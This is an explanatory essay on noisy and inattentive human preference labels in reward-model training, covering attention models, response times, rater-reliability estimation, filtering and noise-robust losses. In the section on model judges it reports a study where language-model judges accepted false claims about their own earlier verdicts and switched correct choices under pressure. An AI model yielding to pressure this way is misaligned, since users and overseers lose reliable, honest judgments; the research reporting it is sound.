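Developers who try to save labels by asking about the pairs on which their model is least certain can end up wasting them when raters' attention is limited. In the Bradley–Terry model, a label is most informative when the chance of each choice is near 50%. But if raters split evenly because they can't see the difference between the options, further labels reveal almost nothing about it.

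### What removing an option reveals

Economists have also tried to infer preferences without specifying how attention works. In *A Random Attention Model*, Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2020) assume that a person has fixed preferences but considers only some of the available options each time, and picks the best of those. Their only restriction on attention is that removing an option never makes the person less likely to consider any particular set of the remaining ones.

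Under this assumption, if people choose A less often after B is removed, they prefer A to B. Removing a rival would normally make them choose A more often. Choices of A made without considering B should be at least as common after B is removed, so the drop must come from occasions when people considered both and chose A.

In the paper's example, a shopper prefers C to A and A to B, but uses devices and search engines that show different numbers of products.

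| Products available | Chooses A | Chooses B | Chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| A and B | 85% | 15% | |
| A and C | 15% | | 85% |
| B and C | | 30% | 70% |

Removing B cuts A's share from 50% to 15%, which correctly reveals that the shopper prefers A to B. No other removal lowers a share, so the method gives no information about C. A more specific model, in which each set of products has a fixed weight that determines how likely the shopper is to consider it relative to other sets, fits the table perfectly but ranks C last, although C is the shopper's favourite.

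Without further assumptions, pairwise choices alone reveal nothing about a rater's preferences, because the rater may have read only the response they chose. Removing one of the two responses doesn't help, since the rater then always chooses the other and its share of choices cannot fall.

To use pairs, Cattaneo and colleagues add an assumption about how often people consider both options. They choose a threshold φ between 1/2 and 1 and require that

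P(considers both) ≥ ((1 − φ)/φ) × P(considers only A),

and likewise for B. If more than a share φ of choices then go to A, people prefer A. With φ = 1/2, a simple majority is enough, but people must consider both options at least as often as they consider either one alone. With φ = 2/3, they need to consider both only half as often, but the winning share must exceed two thirds.

Suppose B is better, but raters read only A 55% of the time, only B 15% of the time, and both 30% of the time. A wins 55% of the votes. These raters don't meet the condition for φ = 1/2, so a developer who assumed that value would wrongly conclude that A is better. They do meet it for φ = 2/3, but with that value 55% is too low to support a conclusion. Randomizing the order of the responses removes the problem if raters read only one response because of where it appears, since each response is then equally likely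 to be the only one they read. It doesn't help if A attracts readers because it is shorter.

The assumption can sometimes resolve an even split. In another of the paper's examples, people choose A over B two thirds of the time, B over C two thirds of the time, and split evenly between A and C. If φ is below 2/3, the first two results imply that they prefer A to B and B to C. Since the model assumes consistent preferences, they also prefer A to C.

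### Larger choice sets

To apply the removal test to chatbot responses, a developer would show some raters three responses and others only two of the three. Some preference datasets already contain choices from sets of four, but these are not enough without choices from the smaller sets.

The test needs about 2,200 choices from each set to detect a fall in A's share from 50% to 45%, with a 5% chance of a false positive and a 5% chance of a false negative. Pooling choices from different raters to reach that number is valid only if the raters share the same preferences and differ just in what they consider.

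An extra response can also break the assumption about attention. If C lists its sources, raters may look for sources in the other responses and consider only A, which has them. Removing C would then lower A's share, and the developer would wrongly conclude that A is better than C.

A more basic limitation is that the model assumes people correctly judge every option they consider. It accounts for a rater who never opens a response, but not for one who reads it and overlooks an incorrect dose. Larger sets of responses therefore help with hidden errors only if they make the errors easier to see, for example because one response contradicts another.

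Larger sets also demand more of raters. *Beyond Labels* (2026) timed people as they selected one word from a set in 25 tasks and ranked the words in another 25. After quality checks, 1,648 selections but only 1,256 rankings remained. People may have been less careful on the longer ranking task, but the checks could also explain the gap, because matching an expected ranking exactly is harder than matching a single choice.

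### What response times measure

A choice shows which response someone prefers, and the time it took may show how strongly. Psychologists often describe the link with the drift-diffusion model. Evidence builds up at an average speed v, with random noise, until it reaches a threshold h in favour of A or −h in favour of B. A clear difference gives a large v, and a cautious rater has a large h. The model predicts

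log odds of choosing A = 2hv,

mean decision time = (h/v) × tanh(hv).

The term tanh(hv) equals the share of choices for A minus the share for B, so dividing this difference by the mean response time gives v/h. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) base their estimator on this ratio in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*.

Response times can therefore separate haste from difficulty. A hasty rater facing a clear difference (v = 1, h = 0.5) and a patient rater facing a subtle one (v = 0.25, h = 2) both choose A 73% of the time, but the patient rater takes 16 times as long on average.

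Response times are much less useful for telling a close pair from a hidden difference. If a rater overlooks an error, evidence builds up slowly, just as it does when the responses are equally good. In Xing's notation, v depends on β times the true difference, so response times don't separate the two cases.

Xing is more optimistic, based on a 2017 experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true difference. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. That is still very little, since identifying which of the four sizes was shown could take up to two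 bits. People can also see the difference between two bars at a glance, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when they miss a large difference.

The drift-diffusion model itself predicts that times add least on close calls. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, derive the precision of estimates with and without times. When the threshold h is known, their formulas imply these values for a pair that raters judge repeatedly:

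| Raters who choose the better response | Ordinary labels that one timed label is worth |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.03 |
| 90% | 2.0 |
| 99% | 11 |
| 99.9% | 72 |

Nearly everyone makes the same choice whether a preference is strong or overwhelming, so response times can help tell the two apart. When raters split 60–40 on a pair, response times add about 3%. Li and colleagues likewise found in simulations that response times improved estimates for strong preferences and added little for weak ones.

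### Response times in preference data

Much of the support for using response times comes from simulated choices. Li and colleagues fitted the drift-diffusion model to people's choices and response times in three datasets, then tested their method on simulated versions of those people. Sawarni and colleagues used images from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of preferences between AI-generated images, but simulated both the choices and the response times with the same model. These experiments show that the methods work if people's choices and response times follow the model.

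In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tested real response times on MultiPref, the dataset that contains the necklace answers. Their method ranks each rater's own choices by speed, which avoids comparing fast readers with slow ones, and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger score differences. They also grouped comparisons by length. In simulations, the method matched ordinary training with 61–83% of the data, but on MultiPref, response times did not help. The researchers suggest that the times were misleading because raters also had to record how strong each preference was and justify it.

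Even in a simpler interface, raters would spend most of their time reading, so a few seconds of hesitation would be hard to detect. Sawarni and colleagues note that reading time may depend on the text. Subtracting a constant therefore won't isolate the time spent deciding.

Agreement between raters was a better signal of preference strength. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked pairs by how far MultiPref's four raters agreed, accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models, rose by 3.0 points. But this takes several labels per pair, and it can't reveal differences that the raters miss. If all four miss an error, they may split evenly, and the reward model will learn that the responses are about equally good.

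Careless raters create another problem, because a fast choice may mean that the rater has a strong preference or didn't read the responses. A method that ranks single choices by speed treats a two-second random click as one of the rater's strongest preferences. Li and colleagues use the ratio of a response's lead to the mean response time, which is less vulnerable to random clicks. Suppose careful raters choose A 90% of the time and take 60 seconds. If a fifth of the labels become two-second coin flips, A's lead falls from 80 to 64 percentage points and the mean time falls from 60 to about 48 seconds, so the ratio barely changes. Distraction affects the ratio more. If instead one label in 20 takes ten minutes because the rater took a break, the ratio falls by about 31%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that varying focus among crowdworkers could make response times unreliable.

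*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) mentions recent methods that adjust β using clicks, time spent or a model's estimate of difficulty. A method that uses time spent has to make an assumption about whether a slow answer reflects care, difficulty or distraction.

Other work uses response times to handle differences between raters. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) estimates the average preference of people who disagree, assuming each follows the drift-diffusion model. Votes count mild and strong preferences equally, and response times could correct for that. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, go further and argue that choices alone can't reveal a new rater's preferences even with unlimited data. But their proof covers a simplified one-layer transformer. The limit comes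 from that network rather than the labels, because ordinary logistic regression would recover the preferences from enough varied choices in the same setup.

### Where raters look

Eye tracking can show whether a rater looked at the sentence that contains the error, which a response time can't. In the experiment with tilted bars, each extra second spent looking at one bar instead of the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, compared with 1.14 for one step of real difference. Xing interprets the link between looking and choosing as a default tendency but notes that people may also look longer at the option they are about to choose.

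Two studies have added gaze to reward models. Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, use models to generate eye-tracking data for a text and report higher accuracy on human preference datasets. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, represent attention as strongest at the point of gaze and weaker further away, and predict preferences better than a baseline.

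Neither result shows that gaze recovers what raters missed. Generated gaze depends only on the text, so it can indicate where readers usually look but not whether a particular rater skipped a paragraph. Both studies also measure success by how well the model predicts people's choices, so a model that doesn't penalize an error will score well if most raters overlooked it.

Eye-tracking data would be more useful for deciding which labels to trust. A developer could set aside a label if the rater never looked at the passage where the responses differ. But the developer would first have to know where that passage is, and a rater can look at a sentence without understanding it.

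### Longer viewing and help with differences

A developer can also try to make raters more attentive and see whether their choices change. Suppose 45% of raters choose A under normal conditions and 60% do when they have more time, so the log odds rise from −0.20 to 0.41. If the extra time increased β and left b unchanged, the default tendency cancels out of the difference, and the rise shows that A is better, even though most raters originally chose B. If the split doesn't change, the responses may be equally good, or raters may still be missing a difference between them.

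Xing leaves experiments on evaluation time, access to information and AI assistance to future work. Doubling the time per comparison halves the number of labels. The formula for information per label implies that, on close pairs, β must then rise by more than 41% (a factor of √2) for the extra time to yield more information overall. A minimum viewing time may not raise β that much, because raters can wait without reading.

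Pointing out where two responses differ could have a larger effect. A tool might highlight claims on which they conflict, or link to a source. To test such a tool, a developer can insert errors into good responses and randomly assign raters to work with or without it. If the share who choose the correct version rises from 55% to 80%, the log odds of a correct choice increase from 0.20 to 1.39. If raters have no default tendency, β has risen almost sevenfold and each label carries about 30 times as much information about the difference between the responses.

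The tool may persuade raters instead of informing them, which would change b and not β. To test for this, the developer should include pairs where the tool highlights a harmless difference or makes a false criticism. If these change raters' choices as much as real errors do, raters are following the tool without checking it.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compared crowdworkers who saw a language model's suggestions while labelling quotations with others who worked unaided. Each person took part in only one condition, and five people labelled each of 200 quotations per condition. A test on preference data could use the same design, with inserted errors supplying the known answers.

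## Estimating each rater's reliability and deciding whose labels to keep

Golden questions, repeats and audits all add work during collection. If several raters judged the same pairs, a developer can also estimate each rater's reliability afterwards from how often the raters agree, without knowing the right answers.

### Scoring raters without an answer key

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 82% of pairs, and rater 3 agrees with each of them on 58%. Assume that every pair has one right answer and that the raters make mistakes independently. If rater i is right with probability a_i, then

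agreement between raters i and j = 1/2 + (2a_i − 1)(2a_j − 1)/2.

The three agreement rates give three equations, and solving them shows that raters 1 and 2 are each right 90% of the time and rater 3 is right 60% of the time. Two raters would not be enough, because an agreement rate of 82% could come from two raters who are each right 90% of the time, or from one who is always right and another who is right 82% of the time.

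Dawid and Skene published the standard method for larger groups in 1979. They had medical records in mind, where several clinicians may record different answers for one patient. The method alternates between guessing the answers and scoring the raters:

1. Take the majority label on each pair as a first guess at the right answer.
2. Count how often each rater gives each label when the right answer is A, and again when it is B.
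3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each answer on each pair.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting uncertain answers in proportion to their probability, until the numbers stop changing.

Step 2 produces a table of error rates for each rater, called a confusion matrix, which can capture a habit such as declaring too many ties. If a rater is equally accurate whichever answer is right, step 3 adds ln(a/(1 − a)) to the log odds of the answer that rater chose, where a is the rater's accuracy. A rater who is right 90% of the time adds 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time adds 0.41, so one 90% rater outweighs five 60% raters.

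This procedure is an example of expectation-maximisation (EM). Each round makes the observed labels more probable under the model, but the process can settle on a wrong solution. The labels would fit equally well if every answer were reversed and every rater were usually wrong. Starting from the majority vote normally avoids that outcome.

Shared habits are a bigger problem because they violate the assumption that raters make mistakes independently. If raters 1 and 2 always pick the longer response, they agree on every pair. If rater 3, who is careful, agrees with them 60% of the time, the equations give an estimated accuracy of 100% for raters 1 and 2 and only 60% for rater 3.

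### How much the raters must overlap

The method needs at least two labels per pair of responses, and each rater must share pairs with several others. With two labels per pair, the developer can arrange this by rotating who works together, so that raters 1, 2 and 3, for example, each share some pairs with the other two. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so the method can't be applied to them.

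Scores based on few shared pairs are unreliable. With 100 shared pairs, an agreement rate of 58% has a margin of error of about 10 points. Even if we knew rater 1's accuracy exactly, rater 3's could be anywhere from 48% to 72%. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the method to MultiPref's 227 raters and found that the lowest scores belonged mainly to people who had labelled very few pairs. A developer who dropped everyone below a cut-off would have removed these people because of how little they had labelled.

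Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that each rater's error rates stay the same on every pair, however close the responses are. A careful rater who gets many close pairs will therefore look less accurate than one who gets easy pairs.

Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues introduced in 2013, deals with this by combining rater reliability with the Bradley–Terry model. If p is the Bradley–Terry probability of choosing A, a rater with reliability a chooses A with probability

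ap + (1 − a)(1 − p) = 1/2 + (2a − 1)(p − 1/2).

This is the coin-flip mixture with η = 2a − 1, except that η can be negative for a rater who usually reverses the right answer. The method fits the scores and the reliabilities together. Suppose we are deciding whether a rater has a reliability of 0.95 or is flipping coins. If the rater chooses the weaker response, the odds in favour of 0.95 are multiplied by 0.12 when p = 0.99 and by 0.91 when p = 0.55.

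Crowd-BT can estimate raters' reliability even if they judge different pairs, as long as comparisons link the responses. For example, it can compare one rater's choice between A and C with other raters' choices between A and B and between B and C. Ordinary preference data rarely have such links because each prompt has its own two responses. A reward model could connect the prompts by scoring the responses, but the reliability estimates would then measure how well raters agree with what the model has learned, including its biases.

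*Relatively Rational*, a 2024 workshop abstract, describes a similar approach based on the temperature model. It assumes that raters share the same values and recovers the ratios between their βs without extra calibration data. It can't recover the βs themselves, because doubling every β and halving every score would predict the same choices.

### Comparing a strong model with a weak one

Chatbot users sometimes see two responses to their own question and click the one they prefer. They know what they wanted to ask, but nobody else judges the same pair, and the company can't insert golden questions or repeats into their conversations. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes generating the two responses with different models, one known to be stronger. A user who chooses at random will pick the stronger model's response about half the time, while an attentive user should pick it more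 often.

Let μ be the stronger model's overall win rate among careful users. If a user has attentiveness η and asks typical questions, then

P(choose the stronger model) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

Suppose a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model with probability μ = 0.7, and a user is equally likely to be fully attentive or to click at random. Each choice of the stronger model multiplies the odds that the user is attentive by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each choice of the weaker one multiplies them by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. After 14 choices of the stronger model out of 20, the odds are 1.4¹⁴ × 0.6⁶ = 5.2 to 1, or a probability of 84%. After 10 out of 20, the probability is 15%.

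Each comparison works like a very weak golden question. With μ = 0.7, distinguishing an attentive user from a random clicker takes about 60 comparisons with a 5% error rate in each direction. Distinguishing η = 1 from η = 0.8 takes about 1,500, far more than most people would answer.

Cai and Li estimate attentiveness with another EM procedure. It starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies across users, calculates each user's likely η from their choices, updates the guess, and repeats. But the choices alone can't separate μ from η. If everyone picks the stronger model 60% of the time, all users may be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or all may have η = 0.2 with μ = 1.

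The researchers suggest having experts label a few tens of comparisons to estimate μ. With 50 labels and a true μ of 0.7, the estimate could easily be 13 points too high or too low. An error that large affects the estimates of how attentive users are, but it matters much less for ranking them, because among users with the same number of comparisons, those who pick the stronger model more often always rank higher. In simulations, knowing μ exactly made little difference to how well the method found the more attentive half of users.

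### What filtering users achieved

Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users, each with up to 50 comparisons. When a simulated user paid attention, they chose the response that a 27-billion-parameter reward model scored higher. Otherwise, they chose at random. Cai and Li kept the 80% of users with the highest estimated attentiveness and trained a language model on those users' labels with DPO.

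The table shows how often the reward model scored the trained model above the starting model. In the last column, the researchers selected users by their true attentiveness, which a real company wouldn't know.

| Models that wrote the responses | μ | All users | Filtered by estimate | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
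| Qwen 7B and itself | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

The bottom row is a control in which the two models are equally good, so users' choices can't show who is attentive, and filtering doesn't help. In a wider set of eight tests, covering two trained models, two prompt sets and two distributions of attentiveness, filtering raised the win rate by 1 to 8 points. The best share of users to keep depended on how many were careless.

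These results show that the method works when users behave exactly as the formula assumes, but not that real users behave that way. The values of μ are also probably too high for people, because the reward model always picks the response with the higher score, while careful people sometimes choose differently on close pairs.

A more serious objection is that the method treats unusual taste as carelessness. A user who likes short answers may read both responses carefully and still prefer the weaker model half the time, which looks exactly like flipping a coin. Someone who picks the stronger model in only 8 of 20 comparisons gets a 3% probability of being attentive. But if the same person picked it in 80 of 200, random clicking would be an unlikely explanation, since it produces 80 or fewer only about once in 400 times. The formula can't represent a user who tends to prefer the weaker model,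 because it doesn't allow η to be negative.

Careless users can also look attentive. If the stronger model usually writes longer responses, someone who always clicks the longer one will pass as attentive. Neither problem could show up in the simulation, because every attentive user's preferences matched the reward model's scores.

Cai and Li acknowledge that some users ask mostly about code and others mostly about writing, and that the stronger model's advantage may differ between the two. They suggest estimating μ separately for groups of similar prompts. This would help with differences in subject but not with differences in taste among people who ask similar questions.

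### Weighting pairs by reliable agreement

Huang and colleagues went further and used estimated reliability in training. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It first applies Dawid and Skene's procedure with three possible answers: A is better, B is better, or they are tied. It then drops the pairs whose most probable answer is a tie.

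For the remaining pairs, RGPO ignores votes for a tie and weights the other votes by each rater's reliability. If P is the resulting share for A, the method calculates

s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P),

which is 1 when the votes are unanimous and 0 when they are evenly split. It then multiplies the pair's training loss by (tanh(s) + 1)/2. This changes the weights less than one might expect. A unanimous pair gets 0.88, a three-to-one split among equally reliable raters gets 0.59, and an even split still gets 0.50.

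The researchers tested RGPO with DPO and two related training methods, SimPO and IPO, on two datasets and two starting models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The baselines used majority-vote labels. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on MultiPref as two win rates against an older GPT-4 model, the first adjusted for response length.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
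| DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO with only the pair weights | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| DPO with only the reliability step | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| DPO with full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

RGPO raised the length-controlled win rate in all 12 combinations and the Arena-Hard win rate in ten. The largest gains came where ordinary training had failed badly. SimPO on HelpSteer2 lowered Llama's Arena-Hard win rate from 36.9% before training to 6.1%, and RGPO brought it back up to 26.1%.

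The size of the gains is uncertain. When the researchers varied how steeply the weights rise with agreement, Arena-Hard scores ranged from 44.3% to 46.6% with no clear trend. All were above the DPO baseline, but the 2.3-point spread is almost as large as the reported 2.9-point improvement.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from knowing which raters are reliable. On MultiPref, RGPO classified 29% of pairs as ties, versus 12% for majority vote, so it trained on 19% fewer pairs. The removed pairs were probably close or disputed, and dropping them might help even if every rater were equally reliable. The smaller training set also explains why training took 19% less time, which the paper attributes partly to cleaner data.

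Huang and colleagues compared RGPO with a filter that removed labels whose raters had reported low confidence. RGPO did better, but the filter removed only 4% of labels. A fairer test would use the raw votes to drop as many pairs as RGPO does.

The reliability scores are hard to interpret. Each is the average of a rater's accuracy on pairs where A is better, pairs where B is better, and ties. Someone who always recognised the better response but never declared a tie would score only 0.67, close to the MultiPref average of 0.65. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated everyone listed first as one rater, everyone listed second as another, and so on. The scores differed between these positions, but some positions may cover harder pairs, since not every pair had the same number of raters.

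### When dropping a rater pays

A developer who knows that a rater is inattentive can drop that rater's labels, give them less weight, or keep them unchanged. Suppose 80% of raters are fully attentive and the other 20% have a lower attentiveness η. If all labels get equal weight, N labels on close pairs carry as much information as N × (average η)² careful labels. The best weights are proportional to each rater's η, and they raise this to N × (average of η²).

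| η of the less attentive fifth | Keep all, equal weight | Drop the fifth | Weight by η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 71% | 80% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 80% | 85% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 80% | 93% |

Dropping a small group of raters therefore helps only if they are less than about half as attentive as everyone else. Dropping very careless raters works nearly as well as ideal weighting and doesn't require a precise estimate of η, but dropping mildly careless ones discards useful labels.

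The table applies only to random labels, since a consistent error, such as always picking the longer response, doesn't average out. Weighting leaves some random labels in the data, which is a reason to correct the training loss as well.

### What happened when researchers filtered harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues show how much the choice of raters can affect the labels. They used *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. They split the raters at the median of an inconsistency measure, and the more consistent half gave scores 13.2 points higher on average. Filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

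The second figure seems to combine two comparisons. According to an appendix, 17 of the 150 prompts change their majority label if only the more consistent half of the raters is counted, and 11 change if only the less consistent half is counted. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Removing the less consistent half would therefore change only the first 17, or about 11% of the majority labels.

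Some of those changes would happen with any smaller group. If 52 of 100 raters consider a prompt harmful, a random half of them would produce a different majority about a third of the time. PluriHarms also has unusually many borderline prompts, because Li's team aimed for 64% of its prompts to fall in the middle of the harm scale. Filtering would probably change fewer verdicts in a dataset with clearer cases.

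The inconsistency measure is more open to question, because it doesn't use repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by a baseline for the same person, because some people use more of the scale than others. But Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts that ranged from harmless to dangerous. A careful rater should score a mild privacy question very differently from a serious one, and the measure can count that difference as inconsistency.

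The upper limit of the scale could also make severe raters look more consistent, because a rater who gives nearly everything 95 to 100 has little room to vary. The baseline mostly corrects for this, since such a rater's scores also vary little across themes. It doesn't correct for a rater who reaches the maximum only on the worst themes.

For example, suppose one rater scores three mild prompts 10, 25 and 40 and three serious ones 60, 75 and 90. A stricter rater adds 30 points to each score, up to the maximum of 100. Variance within the serious theme is 19% of the first rater's overall variance but only 4% of the stricter rater's, so the stricter rater looks far more consistent, though both see the same differences between prompts. On the mild theme, the stricter rater looks less consistent, at 29% compared with 19% for the first rater. Which rater looks more consistent overall therefore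 depends on which themes dominate.

Ghafouri and colleagues report no check for this. A simple check would repeat the comparison without scores near either end of the scale, or measure consistency by whether people put prompts in the same order when they see them again. Until someone runs such a check, the 13.2 points are weak evidence that careless people underrate harm.

The study also doesn't show that filtering produces a better reward model, because the researchers didn't train one on the filtered ratings. They describe the question as open. They found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the differences in raters' inconsistency, so a developer couldn't screen out inconsistent raters by recruiting based on those traits.

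### Telling carelessness from a minority view

The last finding implies that filtering wouldn't remove many more people from one demographic group than from another. Filtering could still be unfair to people with a minority view, because they can be spread across every group. In PluriHarms, removing the less consistent half of raters would make the remaining pool stricter even if its age, education and politics stayed the same.

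Methods that assume one right answer are especially likely to discard minority views. Suppose 80 careful raters prefer thorough answers, 20 equally careful raters prefer short ones, and the two groups disagree on half of all pairs. Dawid and Skene's procedure will treat the majority's choices as correct and estimate the minority's accuracy at 50%, so it will give their votes no weight. If the groups disagree on 70% of pairs, the procedure will treat a minority vote for A as evidence for B.

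Huang and colleagues write that the inferred preference is a statistical summary of diverse opinions and need not be the objectively correct answer. A rater's reliability score still measures how well that person's labels fit this summary.

The case for keeping these raters is stronger if their differences are predictable. Li and colleagues found that models predicted individual harm ratings better when adapted to each person, which would be impossible if the differences between people were pure noise. Part of the improvement may come from learning that some people generally give higher scores. They also found that people with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher scores, although traits alone explained only 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% with interactions between traits.

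Repeating comparisons helps distinguish raters with minority preferences from raters who choose at random. In the example with 80 and 20 raters, both match the majority half the time, but only the minority raters reliably repeat their own choices. Combining repeats with balanced golden questions also separates both groups from raters who follow a shortcut.

| Rater | Agreement with the majority | Repeat agreement | Balanced golden questions | Reasonable response |
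|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, common taste | High | High | Nearly all right | Keep |
| Careful, unusual taste | Low | High | Nearly all right | Keep |
| Careful, often undecided | Middling | Low on close pairs only | Nearly all right | Keep, perhaps with less weight |
| Clicks at random | About 50% | About 50% | Half right | Drop |
| Always picks the longer response | Depends on the pairs | 100% | Half right | Drop |

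A repeat test won't catch a rater who consistently misunderstands the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative when the developer meant emotionally supportive. Asking raters how they understood the instructions would reveal the problem, and clearer instructions might fix it without removing anyone.

Keeping minority labels doesn't guarantee that a reward model will serve the minority. If 80% of labels favour the more thorough of two answers, a model that gives each answer a single score will still rank that answer higher, by 1.39 in log odds. Removing the minority labels would increase that difference and hide the disagreement. A developer who wants to satisfy both groups has to save each rater's identity and train a model that can score the same answer differently for each group.

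### Replacing raters with model judges

Language models that judge responses don't get tired or click at random to finish sooner. Wu adapted the swap experiment done with people to test whether fifteen of these models would stick to their own choices.

Each model first chose between two responses from HH-RLHF and explained its choice. Wu then calmly told the model that it had preferred the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. Models were more likely to accept it when their first preference had been weak.

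In this test, a model could find its earlier choice by rereading its own explanation, so Wu ran another version in which the first answer was only a letter. Acceptance of the false statements rose significantly in four models, most of all in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. But six models still rejected nearly all the false statements, and one model did better without its explanation. The paper's abstract describes a surge "from near-zero to over 50%", which fits DeepSeek-R1 but not the fifteen models as a group.

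Open pressure had a much larger effect. When Wu described the model's choice correctly but pressed it to change that choice, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. This figure covers thirteen models because Wu excluded two whose tests were flawed. Most of the thirteen had resisted the false statement, so they apparently could identify their original choice but abandoned it anyway.

Like the human swaps, this doesn't happen in ordinary labelling, so the results matter most for systems in which a person or another model questions a judge's verdict. The judges were older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, and newer ones may behave differently. A developer can avoid the problem by recording the first verdict and asking for any second opinion in a new conversation that doesn't mention the first.

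Using several models as judges brings back the problem of shared mistakes. If they all favour longer responses, they will agree with each other, and Dawid and Skene's method will rate them as highly reliable and a careful person who disagrees as less reliable.

Developers usually validate a judge by how often it matches human labels, but Ghafouri and colleagues point out that this means little if the labels don't reflect real preferences. If 20% of labels were flipped at random, even a perfect judge would match only 80% of them, and a judge that had learned the raters' bad habits could score higher. A better test set would contain pairs that people had judged twice and record each rater's choices separately. The developer could then see whether the judge disagrees mainly with labels that raters reverse or with choices that some raters make every time.

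## Training on labels known to be noisy

Dropping careless raters does not remove every wrong label. A developer usually can't tell which of the remaining labels are wrong, but can often estimate how many are, and a training loss can use that estimate.

In the formulas below, h is the score of the response the rater chose minus the score of the other, and σ is the logistic function. L = −ln σ(h) is the ordinary logistic loss, and L′ = −ln σ(−h) is the loss for the opposite label. The flip rate is ε, and η = 1 − 2ε.

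### Three corrections for a known flip rate

- Label smoothing: (1 − ε)L + εL′
- Unbiased loss: [(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε)
- Mixture loss: −ln[ησ(h) + (1 − η)/2]

Label smoothing trains the model as if each label had probability ε of being wrong. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* trains reward models this way. The unbiased loss, from *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024), subtracts the opposite label's loss, whereas label smoothing adds it. The mixture loss uses the coin-flip mixture as a training objective. Christiano and colleagues used a version of it in 2017, with η = 0.9.

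Suppose ε = 0.2, the model scores A higher than B by 1, and a careful rater would choose A. A label for A has h = 1, L = 0.313 and L′ = 1.313. A flipped label has h = −1, L = 1.313 and L′ = 0.313.

| Loss | Correct label | Flipped label | Average with 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.513 |
| Label smoothing | 0.513 | 1.113 | 0.633 |
| Unbiased | −0.020 | 1.647 | 0.313 |
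| Mixture | 0.448 | 1.018 | 0.562 |

Only the unbiased loss averages 0.313, the same as the uncorrected loss on clean labels. Chowdhury's team proves that the two are equal for any scores and any flip rate below one half, and counts the lack of this property as a drawback of the other two losses.

The objection matters little for the mixture loss, because training finds the scores that minimise the loss, and those scores can be right even when the average loss is wrong. For example, if careful raters choose A over B 90% of the time, the correct score difference is 2.20 in log odds. If 20% of the labels are then flipped, 74% favour A. Given enough labels on that pair, uncorrected training fits a difference of 1.05, while the unbiased loss and the mixture loss both recover 2.20.

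Label smoothing makes the shrinkage worse, fitting a probability of 0.59, because the flips have already pulled the labels towards an even split and smoothing pulls them further. It can still be useful because it stops a network from becoming extremely confident about a label that appears only once in training. With ε = 0.2, the loss on a single label is lowest at a margin of 1.39 and rises beyond it.

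### Why the unbiased loss can fall without limit

Since L′ = L + h, the unbiased loss simplifies to

L − εh/(1 − 2ε),

or L − h/3 when ε = 0.2. As h grows, L approaches zero but the second term keeps falling. The loss is about −3.3 at h = 10 and −33 at h = 100.

When a pair has many labels, the flipped ones add more to the loss as the score difference h grows, which eventually stops the loss from falling. With the usual single label per pair, a network large enough to memorise the labels can lower its loss indefinitely by widening the score difference on every pair, including those with flipped labels. The guarantees in *Provably Robust DPO* assume that score differences are bounded, so a developer who uses this loss should cap them or stop training early.

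The mixture loss does the opposite. With η = 0.9 and h = −5, it cuts the penalty from 5.0 to 2.9, and the penalty cannot exceed 3.0 (−ln 0.05). The size of the gradient with respect to h falls even more, from 0.99 to 0.11. A label that strongly contradicts the model's scores was probably chosen at random, so the loss gives it little weight.

Giving less weight to labels the model rates as unlikely, as the mixture loss does, helps only if the model's predictions are right. Early in training, or on a distinction the model has learned backwards, those labels may be the correct ones. If the model gives the chosen response a 10% chance of being preferred and ε = 0.2, the label has a weight of 0.90 without correction, 0.70 with smoothing, 1.23 with the unbiased loss and 0.21 with the mixture loss. A developer might therefore start with the ordinary loss and switch to the mixture loss after the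 model has learned the main patterns.
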